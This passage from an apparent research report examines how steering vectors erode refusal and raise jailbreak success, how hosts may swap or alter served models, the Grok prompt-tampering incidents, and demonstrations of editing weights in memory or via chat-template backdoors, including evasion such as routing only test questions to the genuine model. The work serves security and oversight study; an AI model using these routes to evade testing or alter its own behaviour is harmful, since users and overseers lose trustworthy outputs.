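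The relationship was steeper in larger models. When a vector's similarity was 0.1 lower, each unit of steering strength raised the attack success rate by about 12.5 more points on Qwen 7B, about 18 more on Qwen 14B, and about 19 more on Qwen 32B.

Overlap with one direction can't fully explain why steering weakens refusal, though. If it did, subtracting a vector that weakens refusal when added should strengthen refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found roughly this pattern in two Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, both adding and subtracting the vectors tended to raise the attack success rate. *The Rogue Scalpel*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that even steering in a random direction can make a model comply with some harmful requests.

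### Repairing the vector

Li and colleagues tried the repair from the toy case, subtracting the overlap from each vector before using it. This helped every model, but in the five larger ones it reduced the average disturbance to the attack success rate by only about 15% to 25%. On Qwen 14B under one of the jailbreaks, for example, the disturbance fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

They suggest two reasons for the shortfall. Later layers may rebuild the refusal component that the repair removed, since the repair only controls what enters at one layer. Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. If (0, 1) also contributed to refusal in the toy model, the repaired vector (0, 0.8) would lie entirely along it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the second reason. It examined refusal in many contexts, including harmless requests with an instruction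 to refuse everything, and found that even five directions together did not fully capture it.

One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods also removes the overlap with refusal by design. It still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under jailbreaks by 25 points, about as much as the methods that don't remove the overlap.

Li and Kasneci therefore stopped assuming that they knew which direction to remove. Their August 2026 method, called CAST, learns it separately for each steering vector. It starts with a random direction u, removes that direction from the vector, and restores the vector to its original length. It then checks how the model behaves with the result, adjusts u, and tries again. In outline, it solves this problem:

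minimise L_safety(u), subject to L_effect(u) ≤ ε and L_false(u) ≤ 0

L_safety measures how much less likely the steered model is than the original to begin a refusal when given a harmful request. L_effect measures how far the repaired vector departs from the intended effect of the unrepaired one, and ε is the largest departure the developer will accept. L_false measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests. Whenever the current u breaks one of the two limits, the method automatically gives that limit more weight.

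The researchers compared the two repairs on three models, using vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested each vector on plain harmful requests and with six jailbreaks, three of which were not in CAST's training data. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of vector and test in brackets.

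| Model | No steering | Original vector | Overlap removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the overlap undid nearly half of the average damage on Qwen 14B, but only about an eighth on Qwen 7B and a seventh on Llama. It did not improve Llama's worst case. CAST brought all three models close to or below their unsteered rates.

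Removing one component from a steering vector can make a model safer than it was before steering, and the toy case shows one way this could happen. Removing u = (−0.8, 0.6) from v = (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.168, 0.224), and restoring the original length gives (0.6, 0.8). The trait component is still 0.8, but the vector now pushes towards refusal. Real models are more complicated. On the two Qwen models, CAST's vectors mostly lowered attack success whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which a single straight-line effect can't explain.

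The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effects. On Qwen 7B and Llama, they changed the target trait slightly more than the originals, on average. On Qwen 14B, they kept about 88% of the effect overall, and about 75% when the researchers added the vector instead of subtracting it. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions mostly stayed within a few points of those for the original vectors. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed, but refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector.

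CAST takes more computation than a single subtraction. Training used more than 3,500 prompts, and each vector took 90 minutes on one high-end processor for the smaller models and 120 minutes for Qwen 14B. A company can easily afford this, but the developer has to repeat it for every new vector. Li and Kasneci also averaged the directions learned for their three traits and subtracted the average from a sycophancy vector, which reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Running CAST on the sycophancy vector itself brought the attack success rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's.

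Li and Kasneci report that with CAST, the attack success rate averaged over the three traits was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate at any strength they tried. But with the corrigibility vector at the highest strength on Llama, one jailbreak still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering. CAST removed most of the 47.2-point increase caused by the original vector, but a developer who relied on the average would have missed the rest.

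A simpler option is to build the vector more carefully. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector for Llama-3 from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On plain requests, the attack success rate was 5% with the new vector, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering in the same test. With the automated jailbreak tool, it was 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering. The new vector still reduced needless refusals, from 2% to 1%.

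This looks promising, but the result comes from one model. Goyal and Daumé took a very similar precaution, and their models still became easier to jailbreak. A developer could reasonably start with mixed examples, since they have so little downside, but would still need to test the resulting model against attacks.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) presents a broader method, COAST, meant to reduce the side effects of steering in general, not only the loss of refusals. For a chosen steering direction and a required amount of steering, COAST searches for the change that disturbs the rest of the model least, giving more weight to disturbances in some activation directions than in others.

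### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can disturb more than refusal. Siu and colleagues measured side effects with 17 sets of test questions covering seven areas, from bias to reasoning. They summarise an intervention's side effects as the root mean square of the changes in every area it was not meant to affect. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the root mean square is about 7, while the plain average is a fall of 1 point, which makes the intervention look almost harmless.

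Steering had little effect on reasoning, with average side effects below 2 points. The largest side effects were on social behaviour, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong conversations, and on moral and political judgments. Even the direction of some side effects was hard to predict. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

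Steering only under certain conditions usually reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. In one case, conditional steering against hallucination left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken and much more likely to agree with toxic statements about particular groups.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict such effects. It defines 67 behaviours, from coding assistance to the handling of borderline requests, and measures how strongly steering each one shifts every other. Developers could consult the resulting table before choosing a vector. The paper also notes that a side effect only shows up if the test gives the behaviour a chance to appear, so a set of mathematics problems will not show that a model has become more sycophantic.

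Steering can even cause broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can have this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It occurred in the copy of Llama trained on risky financial advice. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a steering vector can cause the same effect in a model that has had no such training. They derived vectors from the difference between models fine-tuned on insecure code and the originals, and used them to steer the originals.

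The tests covered six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. On one set of harmful requests, steering raised the share of coherent, harmful answers from under 3% in every model to between 11% and 58%. Each steered model had a higher share than the fine-tuned model its vector came from. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the increase depended on the source of the vector, not just on steering.

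These vectors came from deliberately bad training data, so the experiment is not quite an example of a well-meant intervention causing harm. But a developer who wants to add a useful skill to a model might take a vector from someone else's fine-tuned model without knowing that the training data was flawed. The experiment suggests that the vector could transfer the effects of those flaws along with the skill.

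Cao and colleagues also found that a steered model can appear safe in testing only because most of its answers are incoherent. At the highest strength they tried on one model, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero, but only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

### Do these results apply to frontier models?

All of these experiments used open-weight models with at most 32 billion weights, and many used models with 8 billion or fewer. Some of the models, such as Llama 2, date from 2023. No one has published a comparable audit of steering for harmless aims on the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't steer them.

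Some evidence suggests the problem will persist. Harm rose more steeply with overlap in larger Qwen models, though this trend was measured in only one model family, up to 32 billion weights. Xiong and colleagues also tried their compliance vector on GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open-weight model from OpenAI. On 50 harmful requests, attack success rose from 0% to 6% without a jailbreak and from 62% to 84% with one. The second increase is too large to dismiss, though the first amounts to only three requests.

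The closest evidence from frontier models comes from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which steering made several Claude models somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. Those tests used vectors chosen for research and weren't designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks, so they can't show what a modest formatting vector would do in a product. Any separate filters on a commercial service would also keep working.

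Frontier models therefore probably share the general risk, though the percentages probably differ. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model itself before release, and repeating the attacks whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change. For a closed model, only people with access to its runtime can try a new vector and see what else it changes.

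## Who can alter the runtime under each way of serving a model?

Whoever runs the machines can change almost everything about how a model behaves on them. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, that is the developer or a cloud company working with it. For an open-weight model, it can be any company with enough hardware, or the user. Many customers never deal with whoever runs the machines, because another company passes on their requests.

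### The parties to a hosted model

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of models sold as online services. It divides the parties into a provider, which runs the model; developers, who build applications on it; end users; outside sources of content, such as web pages; and intermediaries, which relay requests. The paper's "provider" can be the model's developer, its host or both, and its "developer" is the deployer.

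They also sort attackers into six classes by access. Four work from outside the runtime by sending requests, uploading fine-tuning data, planting text for the model to read, or inferring other customers' conversations from timing and packet sizes. Supply-chain attackers tamper with training data, model files or loading software before these reach the host. The sixth class is the provider or intermediary. A provider sees every prompt and answer and controls how the model runs.

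There is no separate class for an intruder on the host's machines or an employee who acts alone. Either would have much of the provider's access without its authority, and the provider would be one of the victims.

The review sets six security goals. Two concern secrecy, for the model and for its users' data. The others are that the model follows its rules, that the service stays available at a bounded cost, that people can trace and audit its outputs, and that customers get what they paid for. Zhou and colleagues call this last goal service integrity, and only 7 of the 120 studies addressed it. Its main condition is that, for every request x,

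D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

M\*(x) gives the probability of each possible answer from the model in the contract, S(x) gives the probability of each answer from the service as it runs, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences between machines. The bill must also match the tokens used.

Suppose the contracted model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. If D is the difference between those rates, it is 0.1, which breaks an agreement that sets ε at 0.02. But a customer who asks once and gets "yes" learns almost nothing about D. A swapped model, an added system prompt, a steering vector or an edit to the weights breaks the agreement if it shifts the answers far enough, whatever the motive.

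### Who controls what

The table shows who has the technical ability to make each change, whether or not they have the right to. An intruder who breaks into one party's systems gains some or all of that party's abilities.

| Arrangement | System prompt | Chat template and sampling | Activations and weights in memory | Who could notice | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
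| Developer serves its own closed model | Deployer; developer can add text | Developer; deployer sets any sampling options on offer | Developer | Developer's staff; outsiders only from the answers | That the developer runs the model it names, as described |
| Cloud company serves a closed model | Deployer; whoever runs the serving software can add text | Whoever runs the serving software | The same party, and potentially the owner of the machines | Both companies; customers who compare the cloud service with the developer's own | Both companies, and how they divide the work |
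| Outside host serves an open-weight model | Deployer; host can add text | Host; deployer sets any sampling options on offer | Host | Host's staff; anyone able to run the published weights and compare | That the host loaded the stated weights and left them alone |
| Deployer runs the model itself | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer; potentially a cloud company, if the machines are rented | Deployer's engineers | Users trust the deployer, which trusts the files it downloaded |
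| Model runs on the user's device | App maker; sometimes the user | App maker; sometimes the user | Anyone with full control of the device; app maker through updates | A technically skilled user | The app maker and the security of the device |
| Intermediary added to a hosted service | Can add, remove or rewrite text | Can change sampling requests or pick another host | No access, unless it also runs the model | Customers who compare it with direct access | That it forwards text unchanged to the stated model |

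When a developer serves its own model, the deployer's system prompt may not be the first text the model receives. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models "What is today's date?" with no system prompt. The bills showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, which suggests that a fixed block of text had been added. Four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, gave the correct date although their bills showed only 11 tokens, so the billed count does not include everything a model receives. Parikh sent these requests through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and could not tell whether OpenRouter or the developers had added the information.

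When a cloud company serves a developer's model, a second organisation may have access to the runtime. The agreement between the two companies determines which one runs the serving software and whose staff can log in. A customer who suspects tampering can send the same questions to the cloud service and the developer's own service, then compare the answers. If there is only one service, an outsider can do little more than compare its current answers with earlier ones.

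A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't depend on a host, but large models need a lot of hardware. The official guide for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, specifies at least 16 high-end processors to serve it with a long context (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). The deployer must also still trust its suppliers. Zhou and colleagues describe a scan of Hugging Face's public models that found 91 containing malicious code that would run when the model was loaded.

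On a phone or laptop, the user has the machine but usually lacks the knowledge to inspect it. Some developers may also want to keep their weights secret from the user, and Zhou and colleagues cover one hardware-based way to do this. Such protection would presumably also make it harder for the user to check the model.

Intermediaries are popular because one account gives access to models from many companies. They can't reach the activations inside another company's server, but they control everything that goes in and comes out. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial intermediaries. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o an identity and a preference early in a 25-turn conversation and later checked whether it remembered them. Over five runs, OpenAI's own service passed all 15 checks.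 One intermediary passed 6, perhaps because it dropped part of the conversation to save money or used a weaker model. Another charged 63% more than it should have under its own published prices.

### Steering a very large model

Most published steering experiments use models small enough to run in a university laboratory. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, shows that size is not much of an obstacle for whoever runs the server. Goodfire worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

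Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source serving engine, to copy activations out of the model as it read text. This is awkward because the engine mixes tokens from unrelated requests into one batch, cuts long texts into pieces, and splits the model across eight processors. The engineers copied the activations after the processors had combined their results, and recorded which text each activation belonged to.

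The modified server handled 14,000 tokens a second on one eight-processor machine. At that speed, ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations, then used the resulting features to steer the model. Goodfire could turn these features up or down while the model was still writing out its reasoning.

The speed applies to reading activations from existing text, and Goodfire doesn't say how fast the server ran while steering. Still, a host that can serve a trillion-weight model already has the machines and probably a similar engine. It would need to add skilled engineering, and Goodfire found that its work on reading activations made changing them easier. Goodfire did this openly, on a model it was running itself, but a commercial host could do the same without telling its customers.

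### Authority and disclosure

An authorised change can be undisclosed, as when a host adds its own default system prompt to a model without telling customers. An unauthorised change is usually undisclosed at first, but the host may announce it after finding it.

Many hosts legitimately use quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. It can alter the model's answers, so disclosure matters. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, penalises hosts that sell noticeably different outputs under the same name without notice, but not hosts that put the reduced precision in the product's name.

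*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 hosted copies of two open-weight models on OpenRouter. Ten used weights of roughly 4-bit precision, had a system prompt that the host documented adding, or ignored the temperature setting, which controls how varied the answers are. Hosts that list their precision or document their prompt give customers useful information, but customers using the six copies that ignored temperature could change the setting to no effect.

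Whether a change is authorized also depends on whose permission counts. If a host's managers decide to replace an expensive model with a cheap one, the engineer who makes the change has the employer's permission, but not the permission of the customer who paid for the expensive model.

### How often hosts serve something else

The newest audit is fairly reassuring. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 hosted copies of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter by asking each copy 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a bird", four times each. Models tend to repeat their own unusual answers, so Parikh could compare each copy's answers with the answer patterns of 94 known models. The answers matched the advertised model for 92 of the 96 copies.

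In one of the four exceptions, a host was clearly selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the copy's three answers identified it as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the copy. Another exception was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which came from Mistral, the model's developer.

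A single bad host can affect many customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent ten requests for Maverick and let OpenRouter choose the host. The token counts on four of the ten bills matched those of the copy that was really Gemma 4.

Hosts on OpenRouter seem to load the right weights most of the time, but often run them differently from the developer. Of Parikh's 96 copies, 22 differed measurably from other hosts' copies of the same model, including 18 that passed the identity test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared token counts for 75 copies of open-weight models on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the official chat template. Some of these had hidden system prompts. *KBF* (2026) checked GLM-4.7 at five hosts that used 8-bit or 4-bit weights. All five passed its identity check, but a more sensitive test could distinguish three of them from the original.

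Parikh's audit is also better at detecting complete replacement than occasional replacement. Mei and colleagues point out that a host can save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. A user could not detect this from any single answer.

The figures are much worse for services that *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. These resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without documenting where they get that access. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them, used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, the researchers ran identity tests on eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 copies failed. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

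Cost-cutting doesn't obviously explain four of the 11 failures, in which the best match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These could have resulted from careless routing or from errors in the test, which wrongly flagged genuine copies 3% of the time in a controlled trial.

Lin and colleagues found similarly wide variation among the intermediaries they tested. Their classifier labelled 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Among the nine intermediaries that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below half at three.

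Zhou and colleagues recount a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, in which 11 of 31 hosted copies of Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. This often-cited figure is a poor estimate of how many hosts had swapped the model, because the test looks for any difference in the answers, whatever the cause. When Wang and colleagues added harmless system prompts to unchanged models, the test wrongly rejected 10 of 15.

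The rate of outright substitution on OpenRouter is probably a few per cent at most. Among undocumented resellers it may be close to half, although that estimate is based on only three services, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly for their popularity.

### Why a cheap substitute can look like sabotage

Zhang and colleagues also tested the shadow services with questions from a medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of them correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though all three had passed the identity test for that model. The researchers suspect the services had cut back the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm it.

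An intruder trying to make the model worse at medicine might have produced the same scores. In both cases, the customer would see the right name and a familiar style, but the model would get more answers wrong.

Safety tests are also inconclusive. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so whatever the resellers had changed seemed to make it safer. Under another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI. A host may not have been thinking about safety when it made a change that affected these scores.

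Innocent mistakes can also change how a hosted model performs. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot describes investigating complaints about Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark scores and tracing a significant portion of them to the wrong sampling settings. After enforcing the right settings on its own service, Moonshot still found widespread differences between that service and outside hosts.

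Wu and colleagues arrange the possibilities from honest engineering differences, through undisclosed quantisation and occasional faults, to deliberate substitution. The most extreme case is a host that recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A hostile edit that stayed dormant during tests would also pass them. Wu and colleagues conclude that testing a model's text can show that a service doesn't behave as claimed, but cannot prove which part changed or whether the change was deliberate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes of substitution. The list should also include tampering by an intruder.

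The host holds most of the evidence that could distinguish these causes. Its engineers can check who logged in, whether anyone ordered a change, and whether a clean restart fixes the problem. A customer can't do any of this without the host's help, and a host that swapped the model on purpose has little reason to help.

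## What hostile or unauthorised runtime changes have been shown in public?

The clearest real cases of tampering come from 2025, when someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Most of the other public evidence comes from researchers demonstrating what an attacker could do. Strange answers from a hosted model usually have an ordinary cause, such as a wrong setting or a switch to a cheaper model, and documented tampering is much rarer.

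### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network Musk also owns. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

xAI published an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that it had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had got round the usual review of prompt changes.

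According to xAI, a new instruction was enough to alter the bot's answers to people across X, without anyone editing the weights or activations. The company's internal check failed, and users noticed the change because the answers were absurdly off topic. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, fewer people would have seen the result, and some of them might have taken it for the model's usual answer.

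Much about the incident is still unclear. xAI did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved. Grok produced what it presented as the instruction, an order to accept the "white genocide" story as real. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, warned in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* that this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent things.

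Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this. Outsiders can't determine whether it did, because only xAI has the logs.

xAI had given a similar explanation earlier that year. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and the company blamed an employee who had acted without permission.

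After the May incident, xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports. Anyone can now read the official instructions and see when they change. However, as with a published chat template, readers can't confirm that the running bot uses them, and an employee who can avoid the review might also be able to change the running prompt without publishing the change.

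Neither measure prevents a bad change that the company itself approves. Later in 2025, xAI reversed further changes to Grok's prompt after the model gave racist answers, and those changes seem to have been the company's own.

Other companies may have had similar incidents that never became public. Grok's replies on X are public, so people quickly realised that many others were getting the same strange answer. Most chatbot conversations are private, so each user would see only one odd reply.

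### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on how its researchers had tampered with a model at a much lower level than the prompt, by changing its weights in memory after the machine had loaded them. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI processors. CNN reported the story first, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

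The researchers altered the model's answers on two subjects. In one case, it gave a significantly higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish report on the work. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting medical help immediately. The attack took less than a minute and gave users no sign that anything had changed, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

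Users would have trouble spotting the problem with either answer. Nobody can look up the correct probability of an invasion, so a distorted forecast can pass for a reasonable opinion. A doctor would recognise the chest-pain advice as dangerous, but most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain are not doctors and might not.

Checking the model's file would not have helped either, because the file was genuine. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), Eclypsium explains that anyone who controls a powerful enough part of the machine can change what is in memory after the usual checks. Eclypsium calls the result an integrity gap, a difference between what the host verified at loading and what is in memory when the model answers. The same gap can affect system prompts and add-ons to the weights,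 since they are also in memory.

Kalaycı reports that the attacker needs access to either a processor that handles data moving in and out of the server or the controller that administrators use to manage it remotely, and that certain protections must be off. An attacker who controls the processor can then read and change the code and data in the server's memory. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the easiest target is the host machine itself, with its operating system and drivers.

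NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios, and that strong protections on memory access effectively block such paths. This is compatible with Eclypsium's result, because the attack needed those protections to be off. Eclypsium says the value of such controls depends on how people configure and use them. The practical risk therefore depends on how many working servers have the protections switched on.

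Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a separate attack on two of NVIDIA's graphics cards that also required a memory protection to be off, which was the default setting. A large AI company presumably doesn't leave its servers on default settings, but a small host might.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products that check the hardware and firmware of AI servers (firmware is the built-in software that controls a device). Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that an adversary could plant a lasting backdoor in the firmware of certain NVIDIA servers, then immediately recommends the company's own platform. Eclypsium (2025) also announced in a press release that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups. NVIDIA also has an interest in reassuring customers, and it had just announced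 a new security platform for AI agents.

Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The demonstration is therefore probably sound, although Eclypsium chose alarming examples and has a commercial interest in the subject.

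It is less clear how precisely an intruder could control a model in this way. Two altered answers show that an edit can change what a model says about a chosen subject, but they are weak evidence about what else the edit changed. Steering vectors often have unintended effects on refusals, political answers and other behaviour, and weight edits may well have them too.

Eclypsium also warned that a subtle change could make a coding model weaken security checks in the software it writes, or choose an unsafe component. This would be serious because the flaw would remain in the software after the host restored the model. Eclypsium presented this as a scenario, and its two main demonstrations concerned forecasts and medical advice.

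### Other laboratory demonstrations

Researchers have shown changes at several other points in the runtime. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* showed that someone who can alter the chat template supplied with a model can change its behaviour without touching the weights, so a check of the weights alone would find nothing. Someone who supplies a shared steering vector, or the examples used to make it, can pass on hidden flaws to every developer who uses it. Cao and colleagues showed a similar effect when vectors from models trained on insecure code made other models give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues openly changed a model's activations to push it away from its usual assistant character, and someone who can write to the activations could do the same secretly without changing the stored weights.

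A cruder attack flips bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers at the University of Toronto, who could run their own program on the GPU, made a model almost useless by flipping a single bit in its weights. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, while iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* puts the worst result at 0.02%. Anyone using a model this badly damaged would soon notice. All five models tested were image recognition models, so the experiment did not show that an attacker could steer a chatbot towards a chosen answer.

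The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that the team nearly gave up after repeated failures. In July 2025, NVIDIA sent its customers a security notice recommending that they turn on error correction, which is meant to repair flipped bits. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* reported that a newer attack had defeated error correction on a workstation card and then taken control of the whole machine.

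The security company Stealthium has shown another way to edit a language model in memory. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious software component rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. Security tools that watch only the main processor miss this kind of change. Like Eclypsium, Stealthium sells a product to detect the problem it describes, but the two companies worked on different kinds of access and reached similar results, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke.

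In August 2026, researchers showed that an attacker with very little access could exploit a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for AI agents. The flaw could let a malicious web page reach a model on a user's own computer and alter its behaviour. NVIDIA rated the flaw as high-severity and fixed it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The change was persistent and might have survived a restart of the model, so it may not count as a runtime change in the strict sense.

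### How realistic is the threat?

The access an attack needs affects both how likely the attack is and how much it adds to what the intruder could already do. The table compares the main cases. Its last column is partly inference, especially for the two cases involving the model's software or a user's own computer.

| Case | Access needed | What else that access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | The ability to change the prompt and avoid review | Other instructions to the bot, but perhaps little else |
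| Eclypsium's edit to the weights | Control of a privileged part of the server, with protections off | Reading and changing other code and data in memory |
| Stojaczyk and Tinoco's edit to the weights | A malicious component in the model's software | Probably reading conversations and altering answers directly |
| The NemoClaw flaw | A malicious web page that reaches the user's model | Probably other misuse of the model on that computer |
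| Bit flips in GPU memory | A program running on the processor | In later versions, full control of the machine |

The Eclypsium demonstration is arguably mostly about breaking into a server. An intruder with that much control could also copy the weights, read customers' conversations or shut the service down. Eclypsium has warned that a backdoor in a server's firmware could control all the software on it, including models, their training data and their results. Someone who wanted money would probably find theft or ransom easier than editing a model's opinions. Much of the remedy is ordinary server security, which hosts need anyway.

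This objection is more convincing for criminals than for a government that wants to influence what people believe or decide. Eclypsium names China, Russia and the United States as states that could use such methods against particular users of AI. Stealing the weights would not change the answers those users receive, and an outage would alert the people the government hoped to mislead.

A quiet change to a model could easily do more harm than an outage that affects more people. If a service answered a million health questions a day, a six-hour outage would leave about 250,000 questions unanswered, but the people who asked them would know this and could look elsewhere. If someone quietly changed the model to give dangerous advice in one answer out of a thousand, then after 30 days it would have given 30,000 dangerous answers to people who had no particular reason to seek a second opinion.

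By this measure, the single-bit attack on image models was close to an outage because the damage was so obvious. The Grok incident was in between, because the bot still worked but repeated its new message so often that people noticed within hours.

Wrong answers can also matter outside medicine. Kalaycı reports that in spring 2026, a faulty US intelligence report produced with the help of AI could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components. This is not a known case of tampering, but it suggests that a false answer can get quite far into a serious decision before anyone catches it. An intruder could try to cause such an error.

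A quiet change is also unreliable, because the intruder can't be sure that the intended target will ask the relevant question or believe the answer. An analyst may compare the model's forecast with several others, and a patient may call a doctor. Edits to the weights can also affect unrelated requests, and these side effects make the change more likely to be noticed. Restarting the model from clean files would undo the edit, although an intruder who still has access could make it again.

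An insider changing a model's instructions is the most realistic of these threats. By xAI's account, this happened twice at the company within a few months, and it took little skill. Flaws like the one in NemoClaw are also a practical concern because the attacker needs little access, but a patch protects everyone who installs it. Editing weights through a server's hardware is probably the least likely threat for most businesses. It requires expertise, a way into the server and weak protections, though an intelligence service could plausibly meet all three conditions if the target were important enough.

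A defence against one kind of attacker may not stop another. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design meant to stop data centre operators from seeing a model's weights or its unencrypted memory. The design does not protect against vulnerable serving software inside the protected area, so it might not stop a malicious component like the one in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's test. It also would not stop an employee with permission to edit the system prompt from adding a sentence to it.

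## Can tampering be detected by checking a model's outputs?

A customer who can't inspect a host's machines can still examine the model's answers. Inference verification means checking that an answer came from the stated model, run as stated. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, from a statistical test that costs less than a dollar to a cryptographic proof that would take weeks for one long reply. Most work well against a host that changes many answers, for example by running a cheaper model, but poorly against an intruder who changes a few.

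### Comparing samples with a reference model

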